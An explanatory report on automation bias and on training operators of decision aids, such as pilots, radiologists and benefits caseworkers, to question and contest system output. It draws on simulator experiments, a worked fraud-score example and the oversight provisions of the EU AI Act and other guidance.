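# Training people who work with AI systems to question, contest and reflect on system output

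## What operators do, how they misjudge automated advice, and what contestation means

An operator is a person who uses a computer system's output to decide or act, or who oversees the system while it works. Radiologists, pilots, benefits officers and intelligence analysts are operators when software alerts them to a problem, scores a case or recommends what to do next. Their employers generally count on them to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested whether operators do this since the early 1990s, in simulated cockpits and later in medicine and other fields. They have found that operators often accept wrong advice and sometimes reject good advice. One proposed remedy is to train operators to question, contest and reflect on output.

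### Deciding, monitoring and being affected

Many operators work with a decision aid, a system that alerts, scores, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the action to a person. A radiologist reading mammograms with such an aid makes a decision on every image and receives the aid's output along with it. Other operators monitor a system that is already acting, as a pilot does with the autopilot engaged. Most of the time the pilot has no decision to make, but if the aircraft drifts from its altitude, the pilot has to notice without any prompt and take over. Many jobs combine deciding and monitoring, and a cockpit crew moves between them within a single flight.

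Writers on the subject call the patient and the benefits claimant decision subjects, meaning people who are affected by a decision but neither made it nor ran the system. Decision subjects rarely see the output or the information an operator could have compared with it. They usually learn the result after someone has acted on it.

### Names for the errors

A driver using a satellite navigation device is also an operator. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output, or the absence of it, instead of checking other available information. The driver shows this bias by watching the screen and no longer reading road signs. A commission error is following a system's wrong advice. For example, the device directs the driver left, and the driver turns despite a no-entry sign at the corner. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when the speed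 limit drops outside a school, the device does not chime, and the driver passes the sign without slowing down.

Some definitions of automation bias are narrower. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This leaves out cases where an operator misses a problem because the system gave no alert. For operators who monitor a running system, these cases matter at least as much as those where they follow a bad instruction.

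Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, say an operator shows automation bias only if evidence against the output was within reach. A driver who follows a navigation device down an unlit, unsigned lane into a dead end has taken a wrong turn but shown no bias, since there was nothing to check the directions against. The authors would also not count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. Both conditions limit what training can achieve, because it cannot teach operators to check evidence that does not exist or that they have no time to read.

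Complacency is the habit of checking a system less than its known reliability warrants, whatever the outcome. A driver who knows that the navigation device's map predates the new ring road but still ignores the signs there is complacent, even on days when the old route works.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Researchers usually measure both as rates over a run of cases. A driver over-relies on a navigation device by taking its bad routes along with its good ones. After one long detour, the same driver may under-rely on it and ignore a correct warning about a traffic jam. Psychologists study under-reliance as "algorithm aversion". Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and others in which people who had seen an algorithm err later discounted its advice, even though the algorithm outperformed human judgment.

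*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, treats both automation bias and algorithm aversion as dangers for officers who use AI. It emphasizes automation bias more, arguing that current AI errors are often plausible falsehoods and seldom obvious breakdowns. It also cites a counterintuitive finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so improving a system does not by itself make its operators better at catching the errors that remain.

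### Eighty students, with and without a monitoring aid

Anyone can miss an event during a dull task, so a missed event in an automated cockpit might be due to ordinary inattention rather than the automation. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Linda Skitka describes an experiment she designed to separate the two causes.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of eight minutes and twenty seconds on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever a map showed the aircraft passing a waypoint, and respond whenever an indicator on a gauge entered a red zone. The flights contained 100 of these events. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended the response.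 The other half had only the map and the gauges.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no message, and on the other six it gave a directive that the map or the gauges contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that their other instruments were always accurate. In a questionnaire afterwards, every aided student recalled that the instruments were accurate, and only 3 of 40 described the aid as perfectly reliable. A student who checked the instruments each time could have answered every event correctly.

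On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The tasks and displays were otherwise the same, so the difference is hard to blame on general inattention. The scoring was also lenient, counting any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not fit a mean of 2.44 misses. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a press account of the 1999 journal version, gives a miss rate of 41%, which fits that mean.

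The aided students also followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives on average. One student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. Students without an aid had no directives to follow, so these figures have no comparison group, and Skitka offers them as a base rate.

These students did not overrate the aid either. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives, but their average estimates were about 81% and 82%. People who believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong still followed most of the wrong ones. They knew that the aid was fallible but evidently did not know when to check it. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. The report contradicts itself on perceived reliability. According to the text, students with the most faith in the aid made the fewest errors, but the table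 of correlations, which is safer to rely on, shows fewer errors among those who thought that the aid gave wrong directives more often.

Still, the aid helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the scores were 83.03 and 71.85. Aided students therefore gave about 11 more correct responses on those events and about 6 fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. At those rates, the advantage would vanish if the aid failed on roughly one event in five. This rough calculation assumes that students would check a worse aid as little as they checked this one, which Lyell and Coiera's finding makes doubtful. It also counts every event as equally serious, although in a real cockpit missing an engine fire matters far more than missing a button press at a waypoint.

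Still, a course that only taught the students to distrust the aid would have put the eleven at risk to save the six. They would have done better to trust it selectively, treating its messages as prompts to act but glancing at the gauge before obeying, and scanning the gauges when no message came. It is less certain that they had the attention to spare, since the aid did not improve their tracking of the target and they rated the work as no easier than the other group did. Skitka later tested instructions and warnings against these errors on other students, with partial success.

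### Professionals, and newer systems

The students were earning course credit, had ten minutes of full practice and had nothing at stake, but professionals also misjudge automated advice. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The alerting system then falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots gave answers that would have passed a written exam: the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

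Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study, by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. 75% of those pilots complied, while 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error. Experience does not reliably prevent such errors. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Mosier's group, however, found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

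These cockpit aids were simple alarms and checklists by present standards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence, they add, seem to vary with the task, the interface and the operator's accountability. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

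Effort and attitude are rival explanations of automation bias. The first is that people use the output as a shortcut to avoid the work of looking at the evidence. The second is that they trust the system more than it deserves, and would side with it even after looking. Jovchevski and colleagues use this to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is following the output without consulting the evidence against it, which they compare to negligence. Strong automation bias is following the output despite having attended to that evidence, which they regard as a surrender of the operator's own judgment.

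Both accounts have some support, under different conditions. In work that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, the belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to commission errors. In their earlier work, where all the relevant data were easy to reach, the same belief strongly predicted compliance with bad recommendations. It seems that when information takes effort to find, errors come mostly from not looking for it, and when it is readily available, mostly from not weighing it properly. The two problems need different training. A clinician who never opens the patient's earlier scans needs a routine for opening them, but that routine will do little for a colleague who opens them, sees the discrepancy and still defers to the software.

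### How contestability entered the AI literature

Noticing an error does little good if the operator cannot act on it. Designers and lawyers have studied this problem separately from the psychologists, under the name "contestability".

Writers on AI design usually trace the term "contestability" to a 2017 paper by Hirsch and others, who had worked on a machine-learning system for assessing and training psychotherapists. They saw that managers could use the system to judge staff crudely, harming both therapists and patients. *Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, sets out the design principles that Hirsch's group drew from the experience. Developers should introduce such a system in phases, among expert users whose feedback improves its accuracy. Users should be able to trace a prediction to its grounds, ask questions and record disagreements, while the developers watch for aggregate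 effects that could harm vulnerable people. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* quotes the group's definition of contestability, "humans challenging machine predictions". In this first case, the therapists who used the tool were also the people it scored, so the question of who should challenge its predictions hardly arose.

Almada, in 2019, argued mainly on behalf of the people whom automated decisions affect, and held that human intervention should begin while developers are still choosing data and models, well before there is a decision to dispute. Kluttz and colleagues focused on professionals who use these systems. Their main example is the lawyer who uses predictive coding, a machine-learning tool for handling documentary evidence in litigation. They argue that publishing how such a tool works does not help much, because it derives its rules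 from data, those rules can be opaque, and its behaviour can change from case to case and over time. Explanations are an improvement, but most are static, and studies disagree on whether they improve decisions. On this view, professionals need to be able to probe and dispute the output inside the system during ordinary work, so that the system also takes in their knowledge, which a complaints procedure outside the system would come too late to achieve.

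Similarly, Kluttz and colleagues note that Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration not to treat certain clinical decision aids as medical devices, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. Access to the evidence lets people challenge a recommendation but does not give them the habit of doing so. The students in Skitka's study could check every directive against instruments on the same screen that they knew to be perfectly accurate, yet they still followed about two in three wrong directives. Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design a research agenda with few settled techniques.

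Alfrink and others then combined the scattered proposals into one framework. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, their framework lists five features of a contestable system and six practices for developing one. The features include interactive control over automated decisions, which mainly concerns operators, and requests for human review, which mainly concern decision subjects. So a contestation tool can be anything from an override button to a form that starts a review.

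### Contesting output and appealing a decision

A right of appeal and a trained operator do different jobs, but they are easy to confuse because one word covers both. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses "contestability" for what designers offer to expert users of decision aids, and "contestation" for what lets people subject to a decision challenge it. For contestation, it draws on administrative law, which has long dealt with individuals disputing government decisions about them.

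An operator contests a system's output as part of the job, with other evidence to hand and ideally before anyone acts on it, whereas a decision subject contests the decision, including whatever the operator contributed to it. If an officer misread a correct score, for example, a benefits claimant may still have a good case. The claimant must also first learn that a decision was made and get some account of the reasons, while the officer had the score on screen from the start.

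Appeals can correct some of the errors that operators let through, mostly commission errors, because people who are refused a claim or wrongly accused have a reason to object. Appeals are much less effective against omission errors. If both the software and the radiologist miss a patient's tumour, the patient receives an all-clear and has no reason to appeal.

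## Deciding what the training must cover

Appeals rarely reveal omission errors, so an organisation that uses a decision aid depends on its operators to find what the aid misses. It makes more sense to base their training on the job than on a general AI course. A general course is easy to buy, but it would teach the same lessons to a radiologist and a benefits officer, whose systems fail in different ways and who have different evidence to check the output against. For each function of the system, course designers need to find out how it can fail, what independent evidence operators can consult, what powers they have and how much time they have for each case.

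### From the job to the course

An alerting system can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. A false alarm gives the operator something to check, but a missed problem comes with no prompt, so the operator needs a routine for checking anyway, such as a pilot's regular scan of the instruments. A pilot may have only seconds to check, but can usually disconnect the automation without asking anyone.

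A score can be too high or too low, and operators can also misread an accurate one. If a vendor's scale only ranks claims by how suspicious they look, a claim that scores 85 may still have only a small chance of being fraudulent. An operator who reads the score as an 85% chance of fraud will be wrong even if the software is working correctly.

A system's diagnosis may be wrong, or it may be correct but miss a second condition. The operator often has access to the underlying data. A radiologist, who signs the final report, can read the scan before looking at the software's output and can open the patient's earlier scans. The time available ranges from minutes in an emergency department to days in a screening programme.

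A recommendation includes a judgment about what to do, so it can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended chemotherapy that did not suit the patient's condition. Its providers counted on oncologists to catch such mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. To judge a recommendation, operators need criteria for a good decision as well as evidence about the case.

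Evidence is independent of a system's output only if the system did not use it. A benefits officer who checks a fraud score against the tax record that produced it will find that the two agree, but this does not show that the score is right. Course designers therefore need a list of the system's inputs from the vendor before they can tell operators where else to look.

They also need to find out which powers operators have in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisers could override the category, but according to TechDispatch, they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A course on using the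 override would have sent some of these advisers back to managers who did not want them to use it. Course designers can ask how many overrides staff made last year and what happened to the people who made them.

Operators can catch a failure only if they have evidence that would reveal it, the power to act on that evidence, and enough time to examine it and act. If they have all three, a course can teach them what to look for and what to do. If any is missing, management is responsible for the problem, and including it in the course only makes operators responsible for something they cannot fix.

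### A benefits office that receives fraud scores

Suppose a city office pays housing benefit to 20,000 people. Every month, a vendor's software compares each claimant's declared income with tax and employer records and gives the claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Claims that score above 80 go into a queue with a recommendation to either ask for documents or suspend payment. Six caseworkers review the queue. If nobody acts on a queued claim within ten working days, the software automatically suspends the payment.

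Of the 20,000 claimants, 400 are misreporting their income. The software flags 300 of them. It also flags 600 of the 19,600 honest claimants, or about 3%. The queue therefore holds 900 claims, only a third of which were flagged correctly. A caseworker who has heard that the software catches 75% of fraud could easily think that three flags in four are right. The course therefore has to teach caseworkers what share of flags turn out to be wrong. The office should calculate that share from its own closed cases, because the vendor's figure may come from a city with different claimants.

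The other 100 cases are among the 19,100 claims that the software did not flag, about one claim in 191. Caseworkers will not find them by reading the queue more carefully. They could review a random sample of unflagged claims, but a monthly sample of 200 would find only about one missed case on average. The dozen or so cases found over a year might have something in common, such as cash work that no employer reports. Somebody has to schedule and pay for this review, and the course can then teach caseworkers how to do it.

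Wrong flags have several causes. The software may match a claimant with a namesake's tax record. It may spread a seasonal worker's annual earnings evenly over twelve months, so she seems to have had income in months when she had no work. An employer's record may be out of date. Some of these errors will affect certain groups more than others, such as people with several short-term jobs, and caseworkers who see one file at a time may not notice. Even when the income figure is correct, the software may recommend suspending someone's rent money over a trivial sum.

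Caseworkers cannot use the tax record to check for the first two errors, because both arise from the way the software uses that record. They can check dated payslips instead, or phone the employer or the claimant. Caseworkers can clear a flag, request documents, extend the ten-day deadline or refer a claim to an investigator. Only the head of the office can change the threshold or switch the software off, so caseworkers need a way to tell her when the same error keeps recurring.

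A proper check takes about an hour, which makes 900 hours of work a month. The six caseworkers have 100 hours each, or 600 in total, so 300 claims go unchecked, and after ten days the software suspends payment on all of them. If these claims resemble the rest of the queue, 200 of the 300 people are honest. No person has decided these cases, so the software is no longer acting as a decision aid. Training cannot make up the missing 300 hours, and reviewing 200 unflagged claims would add to the shortfall. The office can hire more caseworkers, raise the threshold and miss more fraud, or change the default so that payments continue until someone has checked the claim. The course can at least teach caseworkers to start with the claims where a suspension would do the most harm, which may not be the ones with the highest scores.

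The table lists the topics that follow as things caseworkers should be able to do, because knowledge alone does not reliably predict behaviour, as Skitka's students showed.

| Topic | What a caseworker should be able to do | What the office has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the score | Explain that a score above 80 means roughly a one-in-three chance of misreporting | Error rates from its own closed cases |
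| Common failures | Recognise a namesake match, averaged earnings or an outdated employer record | A collection of real past errors |
| Independent evidence | Pick a source that the software did not use and consult it before accepting a flag | A list of the software's inputs, and access to other records |
| Judging the recommendation | Decide whether suspension is proportionate even if the income finding is right | Written criteria for suspending a payment |
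| Unflagged claims | Review a sampled claim without a score to lean on | A random sample and the hours to review it |
| Powers | Clear a flag, extend a deadline or refer a claim, and give reasons | Written authority, and managers who respect it |
| Repeated errors | Report an error that recurs or affects one group more than others | A shared record, and a named person who must answer |
| Deadlines | Put the most urgent claims first and report when the queue is too long | Enough staff, or a default that does no harm |

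### What the EU's AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deal with operators' training. Article 4 covers the staff of providers, which develop AI systems, and of deployers, which use them in their work. Article 14 covers what providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to do. Article 26(2) covers whom deployers must choose as overseers.

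Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but legislators have weakened it. The original wording, which a compliance website reproduces as *Article 4*, obliged providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but under a new sentence they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still take into account what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. According to the recitals, legislators made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

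The benefits office could apparently comply with the new text by running a course without checking whether anyone learned from it. Under the old text, a regulator could ask whether staff had reached a sufficient level, although that standard was vague. Article 4 does not define what counts as a measure, but some detail may follow, because the Commission must publish practical examples and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

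According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. The law names this tendency as automation bias, but it does not define what an operator who is aware of it does differently.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the uneven division of this responsibility between providers and deployers. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and it questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness. The benefits office illustrates both difficulties. Its vendor could comply by printing a warning beside every score, and an inspector could confirm that the warning was there. It would be much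 harder to establish whether the caseworkers still gave the warning any thought in their fourth hour on the queue, and the vendor does not control the queue's length.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Of the three provisions, this comes closest to the analysis of the benefits office because it includes authority and support as well as training. However, what deployers must provide depends on how "necessary" is interpreted, and the paragraph specifies no syllabus, length or test. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes compliance teams that point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Such a chart shows that people have authority on paper, which the Polish advisers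 also had.

The Omnibus left the duty in Article 26(2) unchanged. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has the same wording. But the Omnibus postponed both this duty and Article 14, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

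The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market or in use before these dates until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the benefits office's software counts as high-risk, and the office starts using it before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to put trained and properly authorised people in charge. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the only one of the three articles that applies to the office.

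The Omnibus stops Articles 14 and 26 from applying directly to AI in machinery and requires the Commission to write comparable safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but omits Article 26, so there may never be an equivalent of the deployer's duty for factory operators. For everyone else, the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to groups that include local public authorities. A regulator is most likely to explain what "necessary" training means in those guidelines.

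### American, military and data protection guidance

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, which Digital Government Hub's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* dates to 3 April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum presumes that AI used to detect fraud in government services is high-impact, so a federal version of the benefits office would have to follow these practices or document why its system was an exception.

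Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for operators, so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how staff use it, so a general course on AI would not meet this standard. The memorandum also requires assessment, which Articles 4 and 26(2) do not. But it does not define "sufficient", lets each agency decide how often to train, and does not specify what an assessment should measure or what happens if an operator does badly.

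Agencies had a year to document that they followed these practices and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small pilot programmes are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement after determining in writing that it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must generally publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, so outsiders can see which agencies have waived operator training.

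The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States developed and presented in The Hague in February 2023, has its own training provision but is not legally binding. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and 47 had done so according to a later news item from the US Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing.

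Under paragraph G, states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. Mitigating a bias is a stronger demand than remaining aware of it. Civilian employers could likewise train the people who approve a system's use. In the benefits office, the manager who accepted the threshold and the ten-day default had more influence than any caseworker on how many honest people lose their payments. But the declaration does not specify how well personnel must understand a system, how to test their judgment, or how states should reduce the bias, so an army could claim to have followed it by giving its officers a lecture on the subject.

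The most detailed list comes from the EDPS. Its TechDispatch recommends that training, at a minimum, explain how the system works and what its limits are, show operators examples of its failures, and teach them how to respond to the most common ones. Training should also cover the procedures for approving or rejecting output, the tools for taking back control, and the purpose of the operator's task. Operators need criteria for a good decision when a task calls for discretion and has no objectively right answer. The course should suit people with different levels of expertise. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests that operators could record their own decision before they see the system's, which also makes automation bias easier to detect.

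The list includes purpose because employers may want operators to watch for one kind of error more than the other. In banking, blocking a legitimate transaction annoys a customer, whereas in breast screening a missed cancer can be fatal. The benefits office would have to decide whether it is worse to suspend an honest tenant's payment or to pay a dishonest one for another month. A course designer cannot make that decision, and caseworkers who are not given an answer will each decide for themselves.

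Most items on the EDPS's list match the table for the benefits office, but the list does not include instruction on finding evidence that the system did not use or on checking cases that it did not flag. The EDPS treats information and time as conditions that organisations should provide, separately from the training. That is reasonable, but operators with access to other records may still need to learn which are worth opening. The list also does not specify how many failures operators should see or how long the training should last. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so following the list does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

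None of these laws and recommendations sets a standard for how many wrong outputs a trained operator should catch, so an employer could satisfy all of them with operators who catch very few.

### Green's objection, and the case for trained oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that the whole approach of requiring human oversight is flawed because it assumes that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. Oversight rules then fail to protect people, and they also do harm, because having a human overseer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. For example, an agency can defend its use of an inaccurate fraud score by pointing to the caseworkers who review it.

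Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, describes the same false comfort in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He says too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking over it. That human may then get the blame when something goes wrong. TechDispatch uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who protects the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

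If Green is right, training could make matters worse, because a certificate makes the public more confident in an overseer whether or not the training makes the overseer more accurate.

Older work supports his view. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an impossible task. Staff at Australia's welfare agency faced a different obstacle under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where they differed. According to TechDispatch, staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override these notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets. More knowledge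 would have done little to change that.

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the agency's case before it could go ahead. For example, the benefits office would have to show that its caseworkers clear most of the 600 wrong flags in the time they have. Because they are 300 hours short, the office would probably fail, and the city would learn this before anyone lost a payment.

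The American memorandum already contains part of this. Before deploying a high-impact system, agencies must test it, write an impact assessment and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. But the reviewer works for the same agency, an official there signs to accept the risk, and the public has no vote. The memorandum also does not require evidence that the operators can catch errors.

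Green's proposal also has difficulties. Public approval takes time, and a vendor may update the software after the vote, which could make the evidence out of date. Councillors are also not obviously better than caseworkers at recognising when a vendor's accuracy figures are misleading, although they would have longer to study them and could consult experts.

Those who defend trained oversight accept much of Green's evidence but blame the conditions in which operators work. Sterz and others, whose 2024 study TechDispatch builds on, identify four conditions for effective oversight. Operators need a way to intervene, access to the information required to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and a real commitment to reducing the risks to everyone affected. On this account, the Polish and Australian cases are weak evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms, because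 neither shows what trained people would do with all four conditions in place. The Polish advisers lacked usable information and the freedom to override, and Robodebt's targets turned staff away from protecting claimants.

That is a fair answer to those two cases, but it does not show that oversight works when the conditions hold. Sterz's group presents the conditions as necessary, so operators who meet all of them could still miss most errors. Skitka's students came fairly close to meeting them and still followed most of the wrong directives, though they may not have been very committed because they had nothing at stake. They had also never practised with an aid that failed, and the EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias.

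Fitting intentions may be the hardest condition for an employer to create. TechDispatch describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some of them received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and some from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An ethics module is unlikely to change this if the employer keeps rewarding something other than fairness.

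Agreement rates between operators and a system do not settle the argument either. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If Viogén was right 95% of the time, an ideal overseer would have agreed with it about as often, so the figure alone does not show that officers were rubber-stamping its recommendations, as Green's supporters might argue. One would need to know what officers did in the cases where it was wrong.

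Like Green, the EDPS wants rigorous testing before deployment, and it warns against using oversight as an excuse for deploying a defective system. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Green would require an agency to prove that oversight works before using the system, whereas Article 26(2) allows a deployer to proceed once it has assigned oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

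How much Green's objection counts against training also depends on the job. The objection is most persuasive where operators have only the information the system has and are worse at interpreting it, which is roughly Bainbridge's case. It is less persuasive in the benefits office, where a caseworker can phone a claimant and learn about the months without work, which are not in the software's data. Effective oversight is therefore possible there, but the office would still have to measure how well it works. Before the software goes live, the office could plant errors in a trial queue and count how many its trained caseworkers catch at their normal pace. Green would add that the city must be willing to abandon the software if they catch too few.

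## Letting operators practise with a system that fails

The benefits office could also plant errors earlier, while its caseworkers are still learning, so that they see the software fail before anyone's rent depends on it. A seeded error is a wrong output planted on purpose to train or test operators. To train people with seeded errors, someone has to build the cases, establish the right answers and find time for the practice. Telling operators that a system can fail, or ordering them to verify its output, takes much less work. Psychologists have compared these methods in a handful of experiments, mostly with students, and found that the simpler ones were only partly effective.

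### Explaining the errors and ordering checks

Skitka followed her experiment on the monitoring aid with one on training. She recruited 144 students for the same flight simulation, with 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs, for a total of 96 crews. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. As before, the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

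The experimenters gave each crew one of three briefings. In the ordinary briefing, they told students that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and in the second, that they must. In the third, they repeated this requirement, explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told students how to prevent them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

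Crews with the ordinary briefing followed 3.84 of the six wrong directives on average, close to the 3.92 in Skitka's earlier experiment. Crews ordered to verify followed 3.31, and crews who had also heard the errors explained followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. The fullest briefing also contained the order, so the explanation accounts for the further drop of about 0.7 of an error. Skitka concludes that the order alone had no impact, but with about 32 crews per briefing, her experiment could easily have missed a benefit of half an error. Even crews with the fullest briefing followed more than two in five of the wrong directives.

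No briefing reduced omission errors. Crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and about half of the participants missed at least one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split between the two kinds of error in their 2000 journal article on the experiment. A likely reason is that a wrong directive puts something on the screen that may remind students of the lesson. When the aid gives no message, they have to remember it unprompted while steering.

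The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it did not indicate when a check would be useful. Printing the same warning beside every fraud score would probably have little effect for the same reason.

More surprisingly, a second crew member made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events, the average in this experiment, and watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A pair would then overlook about 0.6 of the six events, compared with about 1.9 for one person. With 48 crews on each side, a gap that wide should have shown up, so the pairs evidently did not watch independently. The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka also cites earlier research in which people in groups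 made more than twice as many errors at spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. Requiring two caseworkers to sign off each suspension may therefore add less protection than it seems to, because each may count on the other to have checked.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but they can reduce it. The fullest briefing cut commission errors by a third compared with the ordinary one, and it took little more than some extra talking. An employer who read only the review's conclusion might wrongly decide that training was pointless. By 2010, Manzey's own group in Berlin had already tested a different kind of training, which did reduce omission errors.

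### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system normally keeps cabin oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically, but it occasionally develops a fault, such as a leaking valve. An aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and lists the steps for handling it. The student carries out the steps and sends a repair order, which works only if the diagnosis is correct.

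Students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings. The simulation hid this information until they clicked on it and hid it again after ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student looked at. The students also had to log one reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random, which gave them a reason to check the aid less.

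In a four-hour first session, the students learned to find and manage faults without the aid. On another day, they learned to use it in three 20-minute units with a total of ten faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check. For half of the students, the warned group, the aid then handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, the practice group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, although its diagnoses were always correct. All the students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how they had done, so the practice group could hardly overlook the missed alarms.

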